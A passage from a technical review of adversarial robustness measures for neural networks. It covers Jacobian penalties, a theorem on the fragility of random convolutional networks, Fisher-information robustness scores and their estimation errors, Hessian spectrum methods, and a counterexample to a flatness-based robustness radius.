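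Janvier and Meunier later tested the plain penalty on the network's own Jacobian, with ten Gaussian probes redrawn for every pass through the data. It stabilised the flame front, but was the worst of the methods they compared on the rigid body. Their analysis suggests why. Let e = f − g be the error in the rate of change. After two steps of length h from the same starting state, using the simplest solver, the error in the state is approximately

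2he + h²(J_e f + J_g e),

where J_e and J_g are the Jacobians of e and g. Shrinking J_g limits the last term but does nothing to make the network's derivatives match the true ones, which is what the term J_e f measures. Shrinking can even prevent a match. A point moving in a circle has a rate of change whose Jacobian turns every vector by 90° without changing its length. If the penalty makes that Jacobian 5% too small, the predicted point moves 5% too slowly, and after ten turns it is on the opposite side of the circle.

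### Flat at the training inputs, steep between them

A low penalty at the end of training does not guarantee a small Jacobian, even at the training inputs. If ‖J‖_F² averages 1 over 50,000 images, it could still be 50,000 for a single image, which is a Frobenius norm of 224. Computing the norm separately for every training image would reveal any such image, but an attacker can choose inputs outside the training set.

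Flattening a classifier at the training inputs can also make it steeper elsewhere. Suppose two training images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, and the difference between the two class scores is 1 at the first image and −1 at the second. Along the line between them, the difference falls by 2, so its slope must be at least 2 somewhere. If training makes the difference flat for a distance of 0.4 from each image, the slope somewhere in the middle is at least 10, although the penalty at both images is zero. The radius that follows from the steepest slope drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

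The gap between training inputs and other inputs also limits some theoretical claims for these methods. Janvier and colleagues prove that if the true and learned Jacobians differ by at most ε in spectral norm at every state, their Lipschitz constants also differ by at most ε, but their training procedure compares the Jacobians only at states on the training trajectories. Nie and Suzuki say that a strict penalty guarantees stability in smooth regions of the flow, but a penalty only encourages stability. Walker and colleagues prove that, under certain constraints, a classifier has the greatest possible robustness at a training image x if its Jacobian there has the form cxᵀ for some vector c. The theorem applies to the linear function that matches the network around x, so it does not cover changes large enough to leave the region where the two match.

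### A theorem about random convolutional networks

A robustness certificate needs a small Jacobian at every input in a region, but proving that a network is fragile at an input requires only one harmful change. A large Jacobian at that input is a first step toward showing that such a change exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses Hutchinson's identity to show that the Jacobian is large.

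They study networks that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output h(x). Each of t convolutional layers combines values from several positions in a grid and applies an activation function. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the results. The grid has P positions, and layer ℓ produces d_ℓ numbers, called channels, at each one. The input has d₀ channels, and therefore N = Pd₀ values in total. The theorem assumes that:

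- the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, scaled as in standard initialisation, and the input is fixed before they are drawn;
- the number of layers is constant, the grid is large, and the number of channels is at least a multiple of log P but no more than P;
- the number of channels does not grow too much from one layer to the next (at most doubling is enough);
- the activation function σ is zero at zero and has bounded first and second derivatives, and its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero: σ′(r)² + σ′(−r)² ≥ 2c² for some constant c > 0.

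The last condition excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, but allows smooth versions of it. By the theorem, for any input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of h with probability at least 95%. The bound on the length does not depend on N. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, its length ‖x‖ is of order √N, so the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√N.

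A single random linear layer shows where this scale comes from. Let h(x) = w·x, where each entry of w has variance 1/N. If x has N entries of ±1, then |h(x)| and ‖w‖ are both typically about 1, so moving x a distance of about 1 is enough to flip the sign of h(x). For an image with 150,528 values, ‖x‖ is 388, and the change averages about 0.0026 per value. Daniely and Mehalel point out that changes of a smaller order cannot fool a random linear classifier, so their result is essentially the best possible.

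### The proof

Let J be the Jacobian of the convolutional part at x.

1. **One direction through one layer.** Fix a vector v and consider one channel at one position. The channel's random weights give v a squared response at least as large as its average with probability above 0.3. Reversing the signs of all these weights leaves the squared response unchanged but reverses the input to the activation function. At least one of the two signs gives a slope of size c or more, so both events happen with probability at least 0.15. By Hoeffding's inequality, they happen in at least a tenth of the channels at every position, except with probability Pe^(−0.005d_ℓ). The layer therefore multiplies ‖v‖² by at least 0.1c²d_ℓ/d_(ℓ−1).

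2. **All the layers.** Since each layer's weights are independent of the earlier ones, the factors multiply, and ‖Jv‖² is at least (0.1c²)ᵗ(d_t/d₀)‖v‖². The failure probability is at most p = tPe^(−0.005d), where d is the smallest number of channels.

3. **From one direction to the Frobenius norm.** Take v to be a random sign vector r, which always has squared length N. Then ‖Jr‖² is at least B = (0.1c²)ᵗPd_t, except with probability p over the draws of both the network and r. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 2p of networks fail for more than half of the sign vectors. For every other network, at least half the terms in the average E‖Jr‖² are B or more, and none is negative. Hence ‖J‖_F² ≥ B/2.

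4. **The final layer.** The gradient of h is Jᵀu, where u contains the Gaussian weights of the final layer, each with variance 1/(Pd_t). The final layer thus acts as a single Gaussian probe, and the expected squared length of the gradient is ‖J‖_F²/(Pd_t). One probe can give far too small a value, but the probability that it falls below 0.0001/e of its expected value is at most 1%. This leaves a lower bound on the gradient's length, g₀, that does not depend on P.

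5. **The output is not too large.** If S is the largest slope of the activation function, the average of h(x)² over random weights is at most S²ᵗ. By Markov's inequality, |h(x)| is at most a = 10Sᵗ with probability at least 99%.

6. **The gradient is stable nearby.** Within a distance 2a/g₀ of x, the gradient changes by at most g₀/3 when the grid is large enough. To prove this, Daniely and Mehalel bound the spectral norm of every convolutional layer. A Fourier transform splits each layer into separate blocks, one per frequency, each small enough for standard random-matrix arguments.

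7. **One step.** Suppose h(x) is positive. Moving against the gradient by 2a divided by the gradient's length keeps the input within that distance. The slope stays at least two thirds as steep as at x, so h falls by at least 4a/3, from at most a to at most −a/3.

Step 3 averages over all 2^N sign vectors to extend a result about one direction to the whole matrix. No probes are sampled, so there is no sampling error, and the only randomness is in the network's weights. Sign vectors are convenient, but coordinate vectors would give the same bound, because the squared lengths of the columns of J also add up to ‖J‖_F².

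The same reasoning can't produce an upper bound. If half the sign vectors give a large value, the average must be large, but if half give a small value, the other half can still be large. A Jacobian with the single row (5, 5) gives 0 for half of them and 100 for the other half, so its squared Frobenius norm is the average, 50. Step 6 also controls the gradient throughout a ball around x, which the training penalty does not do.

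### From random to trained networks

The proof's constants are too weak for networks of practical size. In the most favourable case, with c = S and three layers, g₀ is about 0.000136Sᵗ, and the guaranteed step is no longer than about 147,000. An image with 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most 388. The bound on the step is smaller than the largest possible input norm only for inputs with more than about 22 billion values. The actual step may be far shorter, since the proof loses a large factor at almost every stage, but the theorem gives no tighter bound.

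The assumption about channels excludes ordinary photographs, which have three colour channels. With a 64 × 64 grid and three layers, the failure probability in step 3 is below 1% only if each layer has at least 2,943 channels. If the number of channels can at most double from layer to layer, a three-layer network that starts with three channels can reach at most 24.

Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU, which earlier theorems already cover for fully connected random networks. The proof does not carry over to trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. This removes the independence and the symmetry between positive and negative weights that steps 1 and 2 rely on. Training with a Jacobian penalty also directly reduces the norm that step 3 shows to be large. The evidence that trained networks are fragile comes instead from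 attacks on them.

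## A robustness score from the Fisher information matrix

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed a robustness score that can be computed without running an adversarial attack. They rate a classifier by the spectral norm of its input Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predicted probabilities can respond to a small change in the input. One of their algorithms for computing this norm can underestimate it several hundredfold.

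### The matrix and its top eigenvector

A classifier converts its K scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If J is the Jacobian of the scores, the input Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. (F now denotes this matrix, not the vector of scores.) It is the covariance matrix of the rows of J when row k has probability p_k. An equivalent formula is the sum of p_k q_k q_kᵀ over all classes, where q_k is the gradient of log p_k with respect to the input.

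The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shows what F measures. For an input change δ, it is

Σₖ pₖ(x) (log pₖ(x) − log pₖ(x + δ)).

Expanding the second logarithm in powers of δ gives a first-order term of −δ·Σₖ pₖqₖ, which is zero because pₖqₖ is the gradient of pₖ and the probabilities always sum to 1. The second-order term is ½δᵀFδ. Among changes of a given small length ε, a change along the top eigenvector of F therefore alters the probabilities most, with a divergence of about ½ε²‖F‖₂. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, had already used this eigenvector as an attack, choosing whichever sign increased the loss.

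With two classes, F equals p₁p₂ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the difference between the scores. In the toy classifier, g = (1, 5), so ‖F‖₂ = 26p₁p₂. The norm depends heavily on the classifier's confidence: it is 0.064 at the input (1, 1), where the scores are 3 and 9, and 6.5 where the two scores are equal. Multiplying both scores by 10 would reduce the norm at (1, 1) to about 2 × 10⁻²³ without changing any input's label or the distance from (1, 1) to the nearest change of label, which is 1.18.

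The Jacobian's spectral norm gives an upper bound:

‖F‖₂ ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖₂² ≤ ½‖J‖₂².

In row k of diag(p) − ppᵀ, the diagonal entry is pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same number. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue exceeds maxₖ 2pₖ(1 − pₖ). The theorem in Zhang and colleagues' main text omits the factor of 2, but their appendix includes it. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, proves that the top eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ lies between maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) and twice that value. With two classes, the top eigenvalue always equals the upper bound, so the factor of 2 is necessary. For the toy classifier at (1, 1), the bound is 0.22, about 3.5 times the true value.

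### A theoretical ranking of architectures

Zhang and colleagues bound ‖J‖₂ for four architectures by combining the spectral norms of their layers. VGG is a plain stack of layers, so its bound is the product of their norms. ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so each block contributes a factor equal to 1 plus the product of its layer norms. DenseNet gives each layer the outputs of all earlier ones, and the Vision Transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and combines them through attention. Their bounds are similar products with one factor per layer. The resulting ranking, from least to most robust, is DenseNet, VGG, ResNet, ViT.

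The formulas alone do not determine this order, because the bounds depend on the weights. If every weight matrix had a spectral norm of 1, the bound would be 1 for VGG16, 128 for ResNet-18, about 160 million for a 12-layer ViT with the eight attention heads that the paper assumes, and over 10¹⁶ for DenseNet121. An architecture with a larger upper bound may have a smaller true norm.

The ViT bound is not sound either. It assumes that an attention matrix, whose rows each add up to 1, has a spectral norm of 1. If all 197 positions in ViT-B/16 attend to the same position, the norm is √197, or about 14.

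### Comparison with attacks

The experiments compared the average ‖F‖₂ over 500 images with the success rates of two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps that increase the loss while keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the image. Each attack ran for 20 steps. The four CIFAR-10 networks had been adversarially trained, with CW-attacked images added to their training data. The medical images were chest X-rays.

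| Model and data | Average ‖F‖₂ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-18, medical | 5.95 | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| ViT-B/16, medical | 2.11 | 20.3% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.11 | 95.2% | 100% |
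| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 65.2% | 93.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report a "strong correlation" between the score and adversarial vulnerability but give no correlation coefficient for the score and attack success. For the four CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation is 0.8 with CW and 0.4 with PGD. A random ordering of four models would reach 0.8 or more one time in six. VGG16 was the most robust, contrary to the theoretical ranking. The agreement is worse across datasets. ResNet-18's norm was more than five times as large on the medical images as on ImageNet, but CW's success rate was 37% on the medical images and 95% on ImageNet.

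The coefficients the paper does report, between 0.80 and 0.95, compare the inverse norm 1/‖F‖₂ with a Lipschitz estimate. Both are computed from the same gradients, so some agreement is expected.

A second version of the score averages 1/‖F‖₂ instead of ‖F‖₂, so higher means more robust. On CIFAR-10, it reverses the first version's order of ResNet-18 (125) and ViT (77) and gives VGG16 a value of 97,686. A few very confident predictions can dominate this average because their norms are close to zero. In another set of CIFAR-10 results in the appendix, VGG16 ranks last, with 1.04, and ViT ranks first, with 11.44.

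A before-and-after test on ResNet-18 seems more favourable. Training against CW lowered the average norm from 2.38 to 0.82, a 66% reduction, and CW's success rate fell by 68%. But PGD still succeeded on 87% of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to testing with a different attack from the one used in training, but a score that is independent of the attack should not follow only the training attack.

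*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, allows a comparison with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The team trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and computed the exact top eigenvalue of F for each test image.

| Training method | Median top eigenvalue | AutoAttack success |
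|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.029 | 14.8% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 14.4% |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 22.3% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 20.9% |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 21.7% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 19.6% |

The rank correlation is 0.43. SCP, which perturbs training images along the top eigenvector, reduced the median eigenvalue to a quarter of SPP's without making AutoAttack less successful. TRADES had the largest eigenvalue but resisted AutoAttack better than three other methods. Wei and colleagues expected DenseNet to have the smallest gradient variance of the architectures they considered, which would make it the most robust by this measure, not the least.

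### The largest value over random probes

One of Zhang and colleagues' three algorithms draws M Gaussian probes z, computes zᵀFz / zᵀz for each, and returns the largest result. They call it Hutchinson's algorithm, but it does not estimate a trace. Hutchinson's estimator averages zᵀFz, whereas this algorithm divides each zᵀFz by the squared length of the probe and takes the maximum.

The ratio zᵀFz / zᵀz is a weighted average of F's eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one. As with power iteration, the ratio approaches ‖F‖₂ only from below, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

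Suppose F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, with unit eigenvector v, and the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The ratio is the squared cosine of the angle between z and v. Its average over random directions is 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. The largest ratio is typically about 0.002 among 100 probes and about 0.005 among 10,000. With 100 probes, the inverse score would be about 420 instead of 1. If Hutchinson's estimator used the same 100 probes, the average of zᵀFz would be close to the correct trace, 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

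Zhang and colleagues prove that the maximum converges to the true norm as M grows. In this example, though, a 99% chance of reaching even half the true norm would take more than 10⁴⁶⁰ probes. With sign probes, the maximum may never converge to the true norm. If v points along a single pixel value, every sign probe gives exactly 1/3,072, so taking more doesn't help.

### A matrix the size of the number of classes

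Zhang and colleagues note that random directions rarely align with the top eigenvector in high dimensions, so they replace F with a K × K matrix P whose (i, j) entry is √(pᵢpⱼ) qᵢ·qⱼ. If M is the matrix with columns √pₖ qₖ, then F = MMᵀ and P = MᵀM, so F and P have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, P is only 10 × 10.

Random probes do better on P but still give underestimates. In the rank-one example, the best of 100 probes is typically about 0.57. The table gives results for randomly generated matrices. The errors are for 1,000 probes and 10,000 input dimensions, and the times, in seconds, are for 100,000 dimensions.

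| Classes | Error, probing F | Error, probing P | Time, exact eigenvalues | Time, power iteration | Time, 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 13.9% | 0.0016 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 0.0070 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 97.2% | 73.9% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | – | – | 30.3 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

With 10 or 100 classes, computing the exact eigenvalues was the fastest and most accurate method. With 1,000 classes, random probes saved 0.12 seconds, too little to justify an estimate that may be about 74% too low. The paper also reports that with ten classes, sign probes on P had errors of 54% to 62%, regardless of the number of probes. Ten signs allow only 1,024 different probes, so after a few thousand draws almost every new probe repeats an earlier one.

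These times leave out the network passes. Computing P takes K reverse passes, one for each gradient. With 1,000 classes, it may be better to apply F directly, using one forward and one reverse pass per multiplication. Twenty steps of power iteration then take 40 passes instead of 1,000. The probabilistic upper bounds based on repeated multiplication also apply to F.

A genuine trace estimate would also be conservative, apart from sampling error, because F has no negative eigenvalues and its trace is therefore at least ‖F‖₂. The trace is at most K − 1 times ‖F‖₂, since F has rank at most K − 1. Sun gives an unbiased Hutchinson estimate of the Fisher matrix with respect to the weights, and the same method works for inputs. The program draws one random number ξₖ per class, forms Σₖ √pₖ ξₖ log pₖ while treating √pₖ as constant, and differentiates with respect to the input. The squared length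 of the gradient is an unbiased estimate of tr(F) from a single reverse pass. With 74 Gaussian probes, twice the average estimate is an upper bound on ‖F‖₂ with at least 99% probability.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) chose a trace as their training penalty for the same reason, but they replaced F with the Fisher matrix for the probabilities themselves, whose trace is Σₖ 1/pₖ. This removes the Jacobian, so the penalty doesn't depend on how the probabilities respond to the input. In the toy classifier, the penalty is 1/(p₁p₂) while ‖F‖₂ is 26p₁p₂, so the penalty is largest where the norm is smallest.

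The K × K matrix is also unavailable when an auditor can see only the output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate zᵀFz / zᵀz by nudging the input along each probe and measuring the change in log pₖ. On ResNet-18, this gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95 for the medical images and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 for CIFAR-100, underestimates by factors of about 1,060 and 230. They recommend the method for auditing proprietary models because both versions rank the two datasets in the same order, but a random ranking of two datasets would also match half the time.

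### From a diagnostic to a certificate

Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as "interpretable diagnostic tools" that are "not intended to replace" attack-based measurements. They say that an attack measures how robust a model is to that specific attack, while the Fisher norm helps explain why the model is vulnerable. They also suggest that the score could reduce reliance on attacks and make evaluation more efficient. In their timings for ResNet-18, however, computing the score with gradients took 2.8 times as long as running CW and 3.2 times as long as running PGD.

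A certificate also needs to know how far the probabilities must move before the label changes. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, measure this with the Fisher–Rao distance, which for probability vectors p and r is 2 arccos(Σₖ √(pₖrₖ)). Let D be the distance from the current prediction to the nearest one with a different label. Moving the input a short distance t changes the prediction by at most √‖F‖₂ · t. If ‖F‖₂ is at most Λ throughout the ball of radius ε around x, the label cannot change within that ball as long as

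ε√Λ < D.

In the toy classifier at (1, 1), D = 1.47. Using only the norm at that input, 0.064, would give a radius of 5.8, about five times the true distance to a change of label. The largest norm at any input, 6.5, gives a sound radius of 0.58. Bounding the norm only within the ball raises the radius to 0.82, while the Lipschitz constant of the scores gives 0.63. The Fisher matrix could therefore support a useful certificate, but for a real network someone would have to prove the bound Λ over the whole ball, and the exact K × K calculation gives the norm at only one input.

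The estimate of D must not exceed the true distance. Shi-Garrier and colleagues use the distance to the point where all classes are equally likely, which is easy to compute but can be too large. For a ten-class prediction close to certainty, it is 2.50, but the nearest change of label is at 1.57. They designed this approximation for a training penalty and state that their one-point condition offers no guarantee for perturbations of arbitrary size.

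## The weight Hessian and a disproved robustness radius

The weight Hessian describes how the training loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas Jacobians and the input Fisher matrix describe how a network responds to changes in its input. Engineers measure the weight Hessian to study training, and many researchers have hoped that a network with a flat loss, one that barely rises when the weights change, would also resist altered inputs. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) used this idea to derive a robustness radius from the Hessian's trace. The radius is unsound, and estimating the trace more accurately would not fix it.

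### The trace and the largest eigenvalue

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) released *PyHessian*, a program that measures the trace, largest eigenvalues and whole eigenvalue distribution of the weight Hessian H of image networks. All three measurements need only Hessian-vector products Hv.

The program uses Hutchinson's estimator for the trace and power iteration for the largest eigenvalue. On a Hessian, power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

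The largest eigenvalue limits how fast a network can learn. If the loss is quadratic, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Training diverges if λ is above 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

Yao and colleagues used these measurements to test the common belief among researchers that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, makes the loss smoother. Removing it from ResNets with 32 or 38 layers did make the trace rise rapidly, but removing it from a 20-layer ResNet lowered the trace.

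### The whole eigenvalue distribution

Since positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace, the program also uses stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which gives a fuller picture by estimating what share of the eigenvalues lies in each range. For an n × n Hessian, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random probe and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Multiply q₁ by H, subtract the part of the result that lies along q₁, and scale the rest to length 1. This gives q₂. Continue in the same way, each time subtracting the parts along all earlier vectors, until H has been applied m times.
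3. Form the m × m matrix T whose (i, j) entry is qᵢᵀHqⱼ. Only its diagonal and the entries next to the diagonal are nonzero.
4. Compute the eigenvalues θₖ of T. For each one, take the unit eigenvector and square its first entry to get a weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1.
5. Treat each θₖ as standing for a share wₖ of the eigenvalues of H, and average the results over several probes.

The method works because the squared component of q₁ along any eigenvector of H averages 1/n, so a random probe gives every eigenvalue equal weight on average. *Global Lanczos with Stochastic Error Correction for Trace Estimation of Matrix Functions* (Rinelli, Simunec and Vermeiren, 2026) restates the classical result that m Lanczos steps reproduce the probe's weighted average over the eigenvalues for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. For f(λ) = λ and a sign probe, n times this average is Hutchinson's estimate,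 so each run also gives a trace estimate.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has eigenvalues 3.62 and 1.38. The probe (1, 1) gives a T with rows (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which has the same eigenvalues but weights them 0.95 and 0.05 instead of one half each. Twice the weighted average is 7, which equals Hutchinson's estimate from this probe. The probe (1, −1) swaps the weights, so averaging the two runs gives the correct distribution.

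*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) uses the weights to estimate how much of the spectrum is negative, with a cutoff at a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is also estimated, so an error in it affects the result.

### Large language models

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a language model with about 150 million parameters. By their rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which here is roughly one part in 1.4 million. A single random probe was enough because each θₖ in the lower part of the spectrum stands for a large group of eigenvalues, and the probe's random weights average out within the group.

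Rounding errors make the vectors qₖ stop being perpendicular, and T then contains false copies of eigenvalues already found. Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy fall after about 100 steps at any numerical precision. They therefore stored all 1,200 vectors and repeatedly removed the overlaps between them, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 processors.

At two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum split into a group of large eigenvalues and a long tail. The group had roughly as many eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary has tokens (8,192), and most of them belonged to the layer that produces the output scores. The tail was spread across all the layers. The spectrum changed little between the middle and the end of training. In separate tests, training was close to the limit of stability at every batch size, although gradient noise set that limit when batches were small.

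Storing 1,200 vectors is impractical for the largest models. For a model with 120 billion parameters, they would take 288 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model with ten steps. By the same rule of thumb, they could resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest. *HessFormer* (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It was also limited to ten steps because false copies appeared, and it did not repeat the measurement with other probes.

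Granziol and Juarev approximated each product from two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇ℓ(w + hv) − ∇ℓ(w − hv)) / 2h,

where ℓ is the loss, w contains the weights and h is a small step. This lets each processor work on its own share of the weights, but the result depends on h. On a 160-million-parameter model, isolated large eigenvalues showed up clearly for h between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

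### Traces layer by layer

The trace of H is the sum of the traces for each layer, so an engineer can track which layers are becoming sharper during training. Yao and colleagues did this for groups of layers in ResNets. Removing batch normalisation from the last group reduced test accuracy the most, and accuracy correlated strongly with the trace. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) uses Hutchinson's estimator for each layer of a language model to guide the merging of two models.

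One product Hz can give a trace estimate for every layer, namely the inner product of that layer's part of z with its part of Hz. The other layers add noise that averages to zero but can be large. When Granziol and Juarev ignored the interactions between the 28 layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the relative error in a layer's part of Hv averaged 94%. For Gaussian probes, this implies that a shared probe has roughly five times the variance of one restricted to a single layer. Sharing is still better, because averaging 28 shared probes takes the same number of products as using one separate probe per layer and gives about a sixth of the variance.

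Other projects track one trace for most or all of the network. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) estimates the trace for a model's encoder at each saved checkpoint, using 50,000 training sequences. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the trace as a signal alongside the validation loss, computing it without Hessian products. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the trace of the average Hessian equals the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. A trained network can therefore have a positive trace because its individual examples still have nonzero gradients.

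### From flat weights to a radius

The argument for linking flat weights to robustness starts with a linear model. If a score is w·x, changing x by a given percentage has the same effect as changing w by that percentage. So if the loss barely changes when w does, it cannot change much when x changes by the same percentage.

Walter and colleagues extended this idea to deep classifiers by separating the last layer from the rest. Let φ(x) be the vector of features that enters the last layer, and let W be that layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. The scores are Wφ(x). The relative sharpness is

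κ = ‖W‖_F² · tr(H),

where H is now the Hessian of the loss with respect to W alone. Petzka and colleagues had introduced the measure to deal with a known weakness of the plain trace. Doubling W and halving the features leaves every score unchanged but divides the trace by four. The factor ‖W‖_F² compensates exactly.

For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y, no random probes are needed:

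tr(H) = ‖φ(x)‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Walter and colleagues used Hutchinson's estimator only to check that four earlier layers behaved similarly. Their derivation of the radius has four steps:

1. Suppose the features have Lipschitz constant L and length at least r. Changing the input by a distance d then changes the features by a vector of length at most Ld. This vector equals tAφ(x), where A is a rotation or reflection and t is at most Ld/r.
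2. Since W(φ + tAφ) = (W + tWA)φ, the change to the input has the same effect on the scores as a change of tWA to the weights.
3. By Taylor's theorem, the loss rises by at most t‖W‖_F‖∇ℓ‖ + ½t²κ plus a third-order remainder, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of this example's loss with respect to W.
4. At a minimum, the gradient term vanishes. For K classes and q features, this leaves

increase in loss ≤ L²κd²/(2r²) + KqL⁶d³/(24r³).

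The radius is the largest d for which the right-hand side stays within a chosen tolerance ε. A bound on the loss can also guarantee a correct prediction, because the correct class has more than half the probability when the loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69.

Walter and colleagues (2026) described the bound as "not intended as practically tight guarantees", and much of their paper warns against trusting flatness. When they followed an attack on a classifier step by step, relative sharpness peaked where the label changed, then fell almost to zero as the attack reached a region where the network was confident and wrong. The team had already studied such regions in a 2024 preprint, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues).

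They also multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, which changes no predicted labels but makes the network far more confident and its loss much flatter. Accuracy under a standard gradient attack rose from 0% to 93%. The adversarial images found on the original network still fooled the scaled one every time, so the flat loss had only kept the attack from finding them. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) had already warned that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness, and measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images instead.

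### Gradients that cancel

Opazo (2026) found the mistake in step 4 in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Training minimises the average loss, so the average gradient is zero at a minimum, but the gradients of individual examples can still be large if they cancel. With cross-entropy loss, an example with nonzero features never has a zero gradient, because that would require a probability of exactly 1 and therefore infinite scores.

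Opazo's counterexample has one feature, φ(x) = x, and two classes with weights w₀ and w₁. The training set contains three examples, all at x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The predictions depend only on β = w₁ − w₀, and the average loss is

⅔ log(1 + e^(−β)) + ⅓ log(1 + e^β).

The minimum is at β = log 2, where the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, matching the data. The derivatives of the three losses with respect to β are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which add up to zero even though each is nonzero.

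Moving the input of one of the examples with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from log(1 + 2^(−1)) to log(1 + 2^(−0.99)), an increase of 0.00232. If we choose w₀ = 0 and w₁ = log 2 for the published bound, then ‖W‖_F² = 0.480, the trace is 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/9, and κ = 0.214. With L = 1 and r = 0.99, the bound allows an increase of at most 0.000011. The actual increase is more than 210 times as large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published bound gives a radius of 0.0299. The input change of 0.01 is well inside that radius, but it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

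The label stays the same in Opazo's example, but for the same classifier the published bound also gives a false guarantee about the label. The clean loss is log 1.5, so the label cannot change if the loss rises by less than log(4/3) ≈ 0.288. Solving the bound for this tolerance, with r = 1 (the length of the clean feature), gives a radius of 1.18, but the label changes just beyond x = 0, at a distance of 1 from the clean input.

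Both calculations already use the exact trace, 4/9, so a better estimate could not have prevented either failure. Knowing every eigenvalue of the Hessian would not help either, because the missing term depends on the size of the gradient at the starting point, and the Hessian describes only how the gradient changes from one point to the next. In this example, the trace is the average of the squared lengths of the three gradients with respect to W that the derivation dropped, which are 2/9, 2/9 and 8/9.

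The error is worst for small tolerances. When a gradient is present, halving a small tolerance halves the true radius, but a radius based on curvature alone shrinks by only about 29%. In the counterexample, the published radius is 69 times too large at a tolerance of 0.0001 and about 700 times too large at 0.000001. The 2025 preprint's explicit formula for the radius also divides by the wrong coefficient when solving the cubic equation. The figures here use the correct solution.

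### The corrected radius

Opazo's correction keeps the gradient and replaces the trace with a bound on the curvature that holds for any features. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its features, which equals Wᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y has 1 in place y and zeros elsewhere. Let D be the largest distance between any two rows of W. If the features change by a vector of length d, then

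increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖d + D²d²/8.

The second term comes from a bound on variance. Along any direction u in feature space, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of u·w_C, where C is a class drawn at random with the network's predicted probabilities and w_C is its row. The possible values of u·w_C lie in an interval no longer than D, so its variance is at most D²/4. Taylor's theorem multiplies this bound by one half.

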